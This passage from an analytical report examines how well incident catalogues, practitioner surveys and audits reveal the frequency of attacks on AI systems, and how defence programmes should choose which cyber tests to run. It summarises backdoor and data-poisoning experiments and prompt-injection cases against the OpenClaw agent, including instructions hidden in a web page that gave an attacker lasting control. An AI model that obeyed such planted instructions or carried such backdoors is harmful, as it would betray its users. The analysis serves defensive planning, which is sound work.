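They also exclude attackers who want something other than money, attackers who are after one particular victim, and "Advanced Persistent Threats", which are well-resourced groups that pursue a target over a long period. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that concentrating on chosen victims is profitable only when a few are worth far more than the rest and the attacker can see which ones. A military system or a leading AI developer could easily meet both conditions. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, rejects defending against every possible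 attack when the threat is mass financial crime, but considers it appropriate in high-assurance settings. The economic argument that attacks are rare is therefore fairly strong for ordinary criminals but weak for a state that wants one particular model to fail.

### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people, most of them with industry experience, whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17%) said yes, and the researchers sorted their descriptions as follows.

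| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Another conventional attack, such as a botnet or the theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing clear enough to classify | 9 |

Only five respondents (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning itself, and some of those cases are doubtful. Two of the evasion cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them intentionally. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work of labelling training data. That is a real attack on training data, and it matches none of the incidents in ATLAS.

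Among the descriptions that the researchers could classify, conventional attacks outnumbered attacks on machine learning by two to one, which fits the view that attacks on machine learning are rare. But the numbers are so small that, given chance alone, the true share of attacks on machine learning could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. The respondents were also volunteers whom the researchers found through personal contacts and online communities.

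*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about what outsiders could see or change in their AI systems. Only 4.7% worked on systems where outsiders had access to both the training data and the inputs, which the usual backdoor attack requires. The paper suggests that low exposure may help explain why so few incidents have come to light.

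This explanation is weaker than the 4.7% makes it look, because an attacker does not need direct access. Among respondents who kept their training data closed to outsiders, only 47% said that none of it came from public sources. Of all respondents, 48% adapted models that someone else had trained, and those models could already contain a backdoor.

Exposure to evasion was much higher. About 35% of respondents worked on systems where outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs, which is enough for an attack without access to the model. But many of these systems limited the number of attempts. Nine of 11 published attacks of this kind needed at least 100 queries, which only 29% of respondents allowed. Such limits could discourage attackers from using optimisation algorithms, but they would hardly affect someone who alters a picture by hand and tries it a few times.

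The 2023 survey also asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers centred on 50, with about a quarter below 25 and a quarter above 75, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use. If practitioners cannot estimate how likely they are to notice an attack, it is hard to know how much weight to give their reports of no attacks.

Security companies have published far higher figures. *Survey* (Seals, 2024) reports that one third of US companies in a HackerOne poll had experienced an AI security incident in the previous year. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 99% of organisations in a later Palo Alto Networks survey of 2,800 executives and security staff reported at least one attack on an AI system in a year. Both companies sell security services, and their questions were broader than a request to describe an attack on machine learning.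 The surveys counted different things, so they do not show an increase from 3.6% to 99%.

Even the 99% figure is compatible with very little poisoning. Palo Alto Networks concluded that better cloud infrastructure security could prevent many of the attacks, which suggests that many were conventional and did not involve tampering with what models had learned.

### When silence is informative

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an empty record should count. Let u be the starting estimate of the chance that an adversary uses poisoning, and q the chance that its use would leave no record. Assume that a record never appears unless the adversary has used poisoning. Then

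chance of use, given no record = u × q ÷ (u × q + 1 − u)

Suppose the starting estimate is 30%. If poisoning by this adversary would go unrecorded 90% of the time, finding no record lowers the estimate only to 0.27 ÷ 0.97, or about 28%. If it would go unrecorded only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 0.03 ÷ 0.73, or about 4%. The next table adds other starting estimates.

| Starting estimate | No record 90% of the time | No record 50% of the time | No record 10% of the time |
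|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 57% | 43% | 13% |

An absence of recorded attacks lowers the estimate in every cell, though sometimes only slightly. People who argue that quiet attacks leave no trace can therefore call an empty record weak evidence against poisoning, but not evidence for it. To conclude that an adversary probably uses poisoning, they need another reason, such as the adversary's known interest in the target or technical skill to carry out the attack.

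Arguments about cost and alternatives affect u, while arguments about detection affect q. For a criminal gang, an analyst might reasonably start at 5% and expect half of such campaigns to leave a record, because they cause traceable losses. With no recorded attacks, the estimate would fall to 2.6%. For a state with a strong motive and careful operators, the same analyst might start at 60% and expect a record only one time in ten, so the estimate would fall only to 57%. The empty record is therefore least informative about states like this, which are also the adversaries the economic argument fits worst.

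The analyst also has to get the starting estimate from somewhere other than the catalogue. Someone who started at 5% because ATLAS lists few poisonings, and then lowered the figure because it lists none by this adversary, would be counting much of the same absence of records twice.

The value of q depends on how often the adversary attacks. If each poisoning has a 0.5% chance of entering the record, as in the first section's example, 20 independent poisonings would leave no record about 90% of the time, while 460 would leave none about 10% of the time. An empty record is therefore much stronger evidence against a widespread criminal practice than against a handful of operations.

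The analyst often does not know q. If 90% and 10% seem equally likely values, the absence of a record lowers a 30% estimate to about 18%. But nine-tenths of that 18% comes from the case where this adversary's attacks are hard to record, so the absence of a record mostly rules out poisoning that would have been easy to record.

### How much a clean audit rules out

A clean audit can be better evidence than an empty catalogue. As with samples of training data, if a fraction r of all models contains a backdoor and a perfect test finds every one, the chance that n randomly chosen models all turn out clean is (1 − r)^n. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for r. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer for large samples is

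highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the test detects a backdoor with probability s (its sensitivity), each model tests positive with probability r × s, and the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × s).

| Sensitivity of the test | Highest plausible rate after 300 clean models | Clean models needed to bring the limit down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 300 |
| 50% | 2% | 600 |
| 10% | 10% | 3,000 |
| 1% | Almost 100% | 30,000 |

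If a perfect test finds no backdoors in 300 models, that is good evidence that fewer than one model in 100 has one. The same result from a test that detects only one backdoor in ten is good evidence only that fewer than one model in ten has one. In the bottom row, even if every model had a backdoor, the audit would still find none about 5% of the time.

The sensitivity has to be measured in experiments, which are often small. For example, Bulut's weight-based method found none of the 12 backdoors that changed one character. By the same reasoning, the method's sensitivity to such backdoors could be anything from zero to about 22%. A clean audit of 300 models would limit the rate to about 4.5% if the sensitivity were 22%, but would set no limit if it were zero.

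The 2022 practitioner survey is a rough example. None of its 139 respondents clearly described a backdoor. If they had been a random sample and always recognised backdoors, at most about 2% of practitioners could plausibly have encountered one. If they recognised only one in ten, that upper limit would be more than 20%.

These limits apply only to the population that the auditor sampled, and even a low rate can include a serious attack. If a repository held 100,000 models and a perfect test found no backdoors in a sample of 300, about 1,000 models could still have backdoors, and an attacker targeting one particular customer would need only one.

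### Fears that no finding could contradict

Once people accept that quiet attacks leave no record, it is hard to say what evidence would convince them that attacks are rare. If an audit finds no backdoors, they can answer that the test was too weak. If a better test also finds none, they can answer that attackers may have adapted to it. If no insider ever mentions such an operation, they can answer that the attackers must be disciplined. Each answer may be correct, but people could use the same reasoning to defend almost any fear, including the belief that enemies have poisoned every important model in the world.

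Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a successful attack shows that a system was insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because an attack may still come. Years without a break-in can't disprove the claim that someone will guess a six-character password, unless the claim includes a deadline. Herley had used such a password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident.

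The same asymmetry affects defences. A newly discovered attack can add to the list of required measures, but no observation can show that a measure is unnecessary, so the list only grows. Herley cites the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone who followed it for 100 accounts with strong random passwords would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of π. The measures also can't be ranked by importance, because each one rests on an untestable assumption.

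Herley assumes that people at least recognise a bad outcome when it happens, and notes that otherwise every claim about outcomes would be unfalsifiable. Quiet poisoning comes close to violating this assumption, so the evidence may not show whether fears about it are justified.

An untestable claim can still be true. Herley stresses that the password rules may have value even though nobody gets feedback on whether they work, and he gives several reasons why a useful defence might show no benefit. Passengers on a ship with lifeboats fare no better than others unless the ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a comparison might need millions of users over several years to show any difference. Experiments also provide solid evidence that poisoning is possible. Souly and colleagues, for example, installed backdoors with 250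 documents. The objection applies to people who show that an attack could happen unseen and conclude from this that it is happening.

Herley recommends stating the conditions under which a claim should make an observable difference. "Attackers are secretly poisoning models" specifies no rate, place or test. A testable version would be that at least 1% of models in a given repository contain backdoors that a given scanner detects half the time. If that were true, scanning a random sample of 600 models would find nothing only about 5% of the time. The people making the claim would have to accept the scanner's measured sensitivity before the scan, so that they could not reject it after a clean result.

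The claim that attacks are rare must also be testable. Otherwise, its supporters could dismiss Tay as vandalism, VirusTotal as an accident and the sabotaged labels as a workplace dispute, and keep dismissing new cases indefinitely. If they instead claim that fewer than one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, two confirmed backdoors in a random sample of 300 models would be strong evidence against that claim. At a rate of one in 1,000, a sample of that size would contain two or more only about 4% of the time.

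### Evidence that would favour each side

Several kinds of evidence could distinguish rare attacks from common but invisible ones.

| Evidence | Result that would favour rarity | Result that would favour invisibility |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits with a test of known sensitivity | Large samples without a confirmed attack | Attacks on systems whose owners had noticed nothing |
| New detectors run on archived training data and inputs | Hardly any old attacks | Many old attacks that nobody had reported |
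| Confidential surveys of organisations with good and poor detection | Few attacks in both groups | Many more attacks where detection is good |
| Criminals' messages and price lists that police have seized | A busy trade in stolen accounts and none in poisoning | Poisoning services with repeat customers |

The survey comparison is particularly useful because it works without finding every attack. Suppose researchers use planted attacks to measure detection rates, then survey 1,000 organisations that detect half of all poisonings and 1,000 that detect one in 20. If attackers have poisoned a model at 2% of the organisations in each group, about ten in the first group and one in the second will know about it. If attackers have reached only one organisation in 5,000, both groups will probably report none. The researchers would need to compare organisations of similar size and value, because those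 that attract more attackers may have invested more in detection as a result.

A planted attack that nobody notices shows that a real one could also go unnoticed, but this is not enough to conclude that real attacks are being missed. A search that finds nothing is evidence that a type of attack is rare only if the search could have found it, so the scans of Hugging Face for malicious code are no evidence that backdoors in model weights are rare. Similarly, criminals' price lists would reveal little about a state that develops its own attacks and may be holding them back.

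## What recorded frequencies can support in defence test planning

Under official guidance, US defence programmes choose their cyber tests by studying the system, its mission and its likely attackers. The Department of Defense lists six activities that set the scope of this testing while a system is in development:

- examining the system's cyber requirements
- examining current threat assessments
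- mapping the attack surface, which is every point where an attacker could get in
- helping to work out which components are critical
- using earlier test results
- assessing cyber risks to the mission, with the results of all the other activities as input

One way to assess mission risk is a cyber table top, which the Department of Defense's *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation* (2021) describes as a discussion resembling a wargame. Participants look for weaknesses, work out how an attacker could exploit them and judge the effect on the mission. The results help programmes decide where to spend engineering and testing effort. The *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), published under the department's new name, the Department of War, updated the method to match the latest cyber testing manual.

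A participant playing the attacker against a drone that looks for enemy vehicles might suggest painting the vehicles with a pattern that misleads the drone's detector. If a missed vehicle would endanger troops, the programme could turn the suggestion into a test case. Testers would photograph painted and unpainted vehicles from the same heights and compare how often the detector missed each kind.

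Much of the threat information comes from intelligence. According to a briefing by CSIAC (2023), a Defense Department information centre for cybersecurity, analysts use intelligence to study the threats to each system, and testers then concentrate on prioritised components. Intelligence reports may cover attacks that never became public, but they too can include only attacks that somebody detected.

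Guidance specific to AI is newer. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing among its methods, and Standard lists a separate online appendix on AI-enabled systems for the department's cyber testing guidebook. None of the six scoping activities is a review of public catalogues, although a planner could consult one for a threat assessment or a table top. Catalogues influence planning most clearly through the department's guide to AI cybersecurity risk, which relies heavily on ATLAS for its threats. They therefore help determine which attacks planners think of, and planners may also be tempted to infer priorities from them.

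### What the records support

| Conclusion a planner might draw | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Somebody has used this technique | Supported by one sound case |
| An attack can unfold in this way | Supported for the steps that investigators documented |
| At least this many attacks have taken place | Supported, after removing exercises, duplicates and doubtful cases |
| Attackers use one technique more than another | Supported only if unequal recording could not plausibly explain the difference |
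| Attacks are becoming more common | Supported only if recording has stayed the same or the analyst can correct for changes |
| Attackers will target this system with a given probability | Not supported |
| Testers can leave out techniques that have no records | Not supported |

One recorded case is enough to show that attackers have used a technique, because selection effects can hide attacks but cannot create them. The main risk is that the case itself has been misunderstood. The ID.me fraud shows that somebody deceived a face check with forged documents. The VirusTotal case is weaker evidence that attackers poison malware detectors, because nobody has established why the samples were uploaded. An exercise shows only that a technique can work, not that attackers have used it.

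Case studies are most useful to testers as descriptions of how an attack unfolds, a use that doesn't depend on how common the attack is. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE and its partners have begun writing playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The supporting code lets testers swap in different models, so they could repeat the same attack after each update. But a published account may leave out steps, and testers should not assume that somebody took a step because the account says an attacker "could" have taken it.

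A minimum count depends on what is being counted. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for people who had lost money to deepfake investment scams. It found 21 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that they covered between 23 and 970,166 cases of harm. The lower figure can serve as a minimum number of victims, but neither figure counts separate scam operations. The two poisoning incidents in ATLAS support a minimum of two attacks, or one if the planner doubts that the VirusTotal incident was deliberate.

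### Rankings in practice

Two studies have pooled several sources to find the most prominent attack techniques. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) analysed what it calls 89 real-world attack scenarios, although its breakdown adds up to 88. Tidjon and Khomh later joined other researchers on a larger study, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 93 scenarios that it also calls real-world.

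| Source of the scenarios | Tidjon and Khomh | Foundjem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 15 | 26 |
| AI Incident Database | 60 | 12 |
| Research literature | 13 | 55 |

Research papers supplied about 15% of the scenarios in the 2022 study and 59% in the 2025 study. This change alone could alter how the techniques rank by frequency. Suppose a technique appears in 60% of the scenarios from papers and 10% of those from the two catalogues. Its frequency would be about 17% with the 2022 mix of sources and 40% with the 2025 mix, even if attackers had not changed their behaviour.

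The ATLAS scenarios include exercises too. Version 5.1.0 contains only 11 incidents, so if MITRE has kept its old cases and labels, at least 15 of the 26 scenarios that Foundjem and colleagues took from ATLAS were exercises. At least 70 of their 93 scenarios would then have come from papers or exercises.

The way the researchers collected papers also favours certain techniques. They began with 14 well-known papers on machine learning security and had a language model write a search query, which named data poisoning, backdoor attacks and adversarial examples among other terms. The search returned 4,820 articles, and they drew 300 at random. Random sampling makes the 300 representative of the search results, but those results will include many papers on the techniques named in the query.

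The dominant techniques included gradient-based attacks, automated jailbreaking and hiding backdoors in diffusion models, which generate images. None of the 11 ATLAS incidents involves a backdoor or a reported use of gradients. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what researchers study than of what attackers do.

Both papers suggest that red teams and blue teams (the defenders who oppose them) use the "most exploited" techniques. The studies better support another of their aims, finding threats missing from ATLAS. A planner can add a missing technique to the list of possible tests without knowing how common it is.

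MITRE's maturity labels raise a similar problem. One known use is enough for the "realized" label, so filtering by label cannot rank techniques by frequency. Cunningham and Dotter say that filtering lets users "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats", but a planner who kept only realized techniques would drop Insert Backdoor Trigger and all the algorithmic methods of evasion. The labels are more useful for deciding how much further evidence of feasibility a technique needs before testers spend money on it.

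### The OpenClaw analysis

In February 2026 MITRE went further and used a small set of cases to identify likely attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can carry out tasks on a user's computer without continuous supervision. The investigation by MITRE (2026) covers four cases:

- A security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed on the internet and used them to reach passwords and run commands.
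- Researchers published a poisoned add-on, whose download count passed 4,000 within an hour.
- A researcher found a way to take over a user's computer after a single click on a link.
- Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used instructions hidden in a web page to give an attacker lasting control of the agent.

*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration were common in the cases MITRE investigated. MITRE concludes that focusing on the most frequent techniques helps to "prioritize the most likely vulnerabilities", and treats a technique's maturity as a proxy for its real-world likelihood. The announcement also describes "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on".

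The four cases cannot show which techniques attackers are most likely to use. All four are researchers' findings or demonstrations, so their technique frequencies reflect what researchers tried over about ten days. The sample would be too small even if it came from real attacks, because a technique used in a third of all attacks would be absent from four randomly chosen ones about 20% of the time.

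The security company Trellix describes criminals who tricked OpenClaw users into copying a command or installing a fake tool, supposedly to fix a problem. Doing so installed malware that steals information. Trellix also lists prompt injection through emails and documents, so its account partly agrees with MITRE's. Trellix sells security products and its account has its own selection effects, but it shows that a tester who used only MITRE's common techniques would miss a method that criminals were using.

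Bias in the public record affects the idea of a chokepoint less, because the idea concerns how the system works. If several routes to a harmful action all require the agent to run a tool, a check before each use of the tool could block all of them. Testers can confirm this on their own copy of the system without knowing how often attackers take each route.

### Trends and exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a technology is becoming more harmful or people are just using it more. An analyst first defines who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods and compares their growth:

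growth in harm per use = growth in harm ÷ growth in exposure

Their example of self-driving vehicles in the United States shows why the division matters. Reported crashes with injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, a factor of 1.9, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, a factor of about 3.3. Crashes per mile therefore fell by about 40%.

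For attacks, the calculation also has to include changes in recording:

growth in records = growth in exposure × growth in attacks per system × growth in inclusion probability

If the inclusion probability stays the same, recorded attacks grow by the same factor as actual attacks, so an analyst can measure the growth without knowing the probability. Suppose records of prompt injection rise from 40 to 120. If the inclusion probability is 4% in both years, attacks have risen from 1,000 to 3,000. If it is 1%, they have risen from 4,000 to 12,000, which is also a threefold increase.

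Now suppose a new scanner raised the inclusion probability from 4% to 6% between the two years. The same records would then mean that attacks had risen from 1,000 to 2,000. If the number of systems had also doubled, attacks per system would not have changed, but an analyst who overlooked the scanner would report that they had risen by 50%. A law requiring companies to publish severe incidents would similarly raise the count from the day it took effect, most of all for techniques that cause severe harm.

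An analyst can sometimes correct for a change in how attacks are detected or reported. If the files from the earlier year still exist, the new scanner can search them too. If not, a company can run the old and new scanners side by side for a while and count only the attacks the old one finds. If a new law requires disclosure, the analyst can set aside the cases that companies published only because of it.

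Bias can also change while recording practices stay the same. Suppose crude poisonings have a 10% chance of entering the record and subtle ones a 1% chance. In one year, attackers carry out 100 crude poisonings and no subtle ones, producing about ten records. The next year, they carry out 50 crude and 500 subtle ones, again producing about ten records. Attacks have risen more than fivefold, but the recorded count is flat because attackers have moved to a method that defenders seldom notice.

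Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate harm is particularly difficult for their method, because attackers do not disclose what they do and failed attacks go unreported. When they examined data breaches from AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies, they declined to give a trend. In data from the telecommunications company Verizon, breaches of all kinds at these companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The organisations that supply Verizon's data change from year to year, which could explain much of the fall. To measure exposure, the researchers would also have needed the number of attempted attacks, including failed and unnoticed ones.

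### The chance of an attack on one system

The risk to one organisation is hard to estimate from a count of breaches, as the same data show. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that between 1,500 and 2,500 financial companies worldwide have at least 1,000 employees. Dividing the 50 breaches in the later year by 2,500 companies gives a rate of 2%. But Verizon's data for that year include another 892 financial breaches at organisations of unknown size. If all 892 were at large companies, and there were only 1,500 such companies, the rate would be 63%. Neither figure accounts for unreported breaches or for companies breached more than once.

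Financial companies have legal duties to disclose breaches, and researchers can at least estimate how many companies there are. Planners usually lack both advantages for attacks on AI models. An average rate also would not apply to a particular military system, because attackers choose targets for their value and how easy they are to reach. A base rate for attacks on online face checks is therefore almost no help in estimating how often a targeting system on a closed network will be attacked.

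A planner needs a reason other than a lack of records to leave a technique out of testing, because a lack of records is weak evidence when attacks are quiet. There is often a good reason. For example, if a programme trains its model only on images from its own sensors, an attacker cannot poison the model by taking over an expired website, so the planner can drop that test. The planner has to reconsider if the programme later adds public images.

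### From civilian records to a wartime adversary

Most of the ATLAS incidents involve companies, public agencies and consumer services, and many of the attackers wanted money or computing power. A wartime adversary might want a drone to miss a vehicle or a logistics system to send fuel to the wrong base. Such an adversary would attack different systems and might reach them through a supplier or by changing what their sensors see.

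War would also make attacks harder to recognise. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) distinguishes adversaries' attacks on military AI models from the risks of using any such system in the field. A detector could fail because of an attack, but also because of smoke, damage or unfamiliar terrain, and troops under fire would have little opportunity to find out which.

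An adversary may also hold back an attack until it matters most. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice for a government that has a way into an opponent's computers. Each year the government sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use it. The model has these terms:

- **Stakes (s):** what the attacker would gain from using the attack this year. The attacker knows this year's stakes and how likely different stakes are in future years, but not when they will occur.
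- **Threshold (T):** the lowest stakes at which the attacker will use it.
- **Stealth (S):** the chance that the attack will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- **Persistence (P):** the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it now.
- **Discount rate (w):** the value today of a gain that comes a year later. At 0.9, a gain of 100 next year is worth 90 now.

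If G(T) is the average gain when the stakes reach the threshold, the value V of having the attack is

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

The left part covers years in which the attacker uses the attack, gains from it and may be able to use it again. The right part covers years of waiting. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

The attacker chooses the threshold that makes V largest. Suppose the stakes are 1 in peacetime and 100 in war, each year has a 5% chance of war, and the discount rate is 0.9. Suppose also that an attack has a 0.9 probability of still working next year if unused, but only 0.3 if used. The attack is worth 5.95 ÷ 0.73, or about 8.2, to an attacker who uses it every year, and 5 ÷ 0.217, or about 23, to one who waits for war. The next table compares this attack with two others at the same discount rate.

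| Attack | Persistence | Stealth | Value if used every year | Value if saved for war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts if unused, but easily lost after use | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Soon stops working in any case | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Lasts whether used or not | 0.9 | 0.88 | 28.6 | 26.2 |

A misleading paint pattern could belong in the top row if the military seldom updates its detector. Once the defenders have photographed the pattern, they can train the detector to recognise it, so an attacker has good reason to save the pattern for a war. An image that fools only the current version of a frequently updated model belongs in the middle row. A backdoor that nobody notices after use could belong in the bottom row.

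An attacker will save the attack in the top row and may use the one in the bottom row every year without anybody noticing, so the short-lived attack is the most likely of the three to appear in peacetime records. Criminals add to this imbalance because, as Axelrod and Iliev point out, someone who sells stolen credit card details faces roughly constant stakes and should use an attack as soon and for as long as possible.

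An attack can still have stealth in the model after defenders detect it, because it can still work next year if they fail to fix the weakness. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of Chinese cyber espionage. Targets often discovered it, but many had not kept their defences up to date.

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to known cases, with mixed results. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four undisclosed software flaws. Any of these could have become public, so its persistence was probably low. It was also hidden well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. Under the model, such an attack is best used early, which is apparently what happened. But in 2010 China cut off exports of rare-earth minerals during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Other countries responded by investing in their own production, and Axelrod and Iliev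 think China would have done better to wait. A real government may therefore reveal an attack sooner than is best under the model.

The inputs for AI are also uncertain. In the RAND study of software exploits, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical year, which alone would imply a persistence of about 0.94. Persistence could be much lower for AI, because a developer who retrains a model may disable an attack without knowing it existed. Frequent retraining could then lead an adversary to use an attack early, when defenders still have time to learn from it.

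The model can explain why an adversary might not have used an attack yet, but it cannot show that the adversary has one in reserve. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979), which introduced the model, suggested that leaders may become overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large.

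### A break-even test for rankings

A planner can check whether a ranking is robust without knowing any of the inclusion probabilities. For two techniques, A and B,

records of A ÷ records of B = (attacks with A ÷ attacks with B) × (inclusion probability of A ÷ inclusion probability of B)

If a catalogue has 50 records of prompt injection and one of poisoning, poisoning can be the more common attack only if a prompt injection attack is more than 50 times as likely as a poisoning attack to be recorded. The planner has to judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

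A factor of 50 can arise from a factor of only about 2.7 at each of the four stages from detection to cataloguing. Reporting rates alone can differ widely. Mengesha and colleagues cite research in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints. By comparison, about 91% of wildlife collisions with US commercial aircraft reached the aviation regulator's systems. These rates differ by a factor of 19, and a further factor of 2.6 at detection would bring the total to 50. Neither figure concerns AI, but they show that a planner should not dismiss a factor of 50 when comparing a conspicuous attack with a quiet one.

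A technique that averages 4.7 records a year will produce one or none in about 5% of years. Allowing for such a year lowers the break-even factor further, from 50 to about 11. If poisoning had no records at all, the planner could use three in place of zero, since a technique that averages three records a year will produce none in about 5% of years. The factor would then be about 17.

| Comparison | Break-even factor | Reasonable judgement |
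|---|---|---|
| 50 prompt injections and one poisoning (invented) | 50, or about 11 after allowing for chance | Unequal recording could explain the ranking |
| 50 prompt injections in emails and one in calendar invitations, found by the same scanner (invented) | 50, or about 11 after allowing for chance | The ranking is probably right, if the scanner reads both equally well |
| Four evasion incidents and two poisonings in ATLAS | 2 | The ranking is worth almost nothing |

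The test applies only to real attacks, so the planner has to remove exercises from the counts first.

### Choosing the tests

Even a correct ranking of attacks by frequency would not be enough to decide which to test first. The planner also has to consider whether each attack is feasible, whether the adversary could get the access required, how the attack would affect the mission, and how much it would cost to test. The answers for the drone's vehicle detector might look like this.

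| Attack | Feasibility and access | Consequence | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading paint | Shown in exercises; no access to the drone's software needed | Missed vehicles | Moderate: paint, vehicles and flying time |
| Poisoned training images | Shown in experiments; possible only if outsiders can influence the data | The whole fleet could miss a chosen vehicle | High: testers must train extra models |
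| Stolen maintenance login | Common in conventional attacks; possible if the network is reachable | An attacker could replace the model | Low: a standard security test |
| Prompt injection | No route, because the detector reads no instructions | None | Not needed |

Prompt injection might have by far the most records of the four attacks, but the planner can leave it out of the tests. The stolen login attack is worth testing because it is feasible and the test is cheap. The paint attack is worth testing even without a recorded use in battle, because an adversary needs no access to the software and the effect would be serious. Whether to pay for the poisoning test depends on where the training data comes from.

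When a planner has to estimate the likelihood of an attack, a range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure. Suppose a login attack has a 20% to 40% chance of happening and would cause one unit of damage, while a poisoning attack has a 0.1% to 10% chance and would cause 50. The expected damage is 0.2 to 0.4 units for the login attack and 0.05 to 5 for the poisoning. Nobody knows the poisoning probability precisely enough to say which expected damage is larger, so the planner has reason to do some testing for both. If poisoning would cause only one unit of damage, its expected damage would be at most 0.1, and the login attack would rank higher throughout both ranges.

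Some testing should also cover attacks with no records. A programme with 50 test days might reserve ten for this, although no formula gives the right share. Testers could spend some of those days on techniques researchers have demonstrated and others on weaknesses that came up in the tabletop exercise. They could leave the last few free for a red team that has not seen the test plan. Reviewing earlier test results is already one of the department's six scoping activities, so the programme can adjust the share over time. If testers keep finding serious weaknesses on the reserved days, the programme should reserve more next time.

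A programme manager could object that budgets are limited and some tests have to come first. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. A biased ranking of attacks may seem better than none, and a record of real attacks at least keeps planners from spending the whole budget on speculative ones.

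The manager is right that planners need a ranking, but it should be a ranking of tests, which they can build from the questions about access, consequence and cost. Recorded attacks should still come early in many plans, because both testers and adversaries can easily copy a published attack. Dividing the budget by recorded shares is much harder to justify. In the invented catalogue with 50 prompt injections and one poisoning, the true ratio was 5 to 1. A planner who split 50 test days by the records would give poisoning about one day, instead of about eight under the true ratio. An adversary can read the same catalogue and has good reason to look for the attacks that were tested least.
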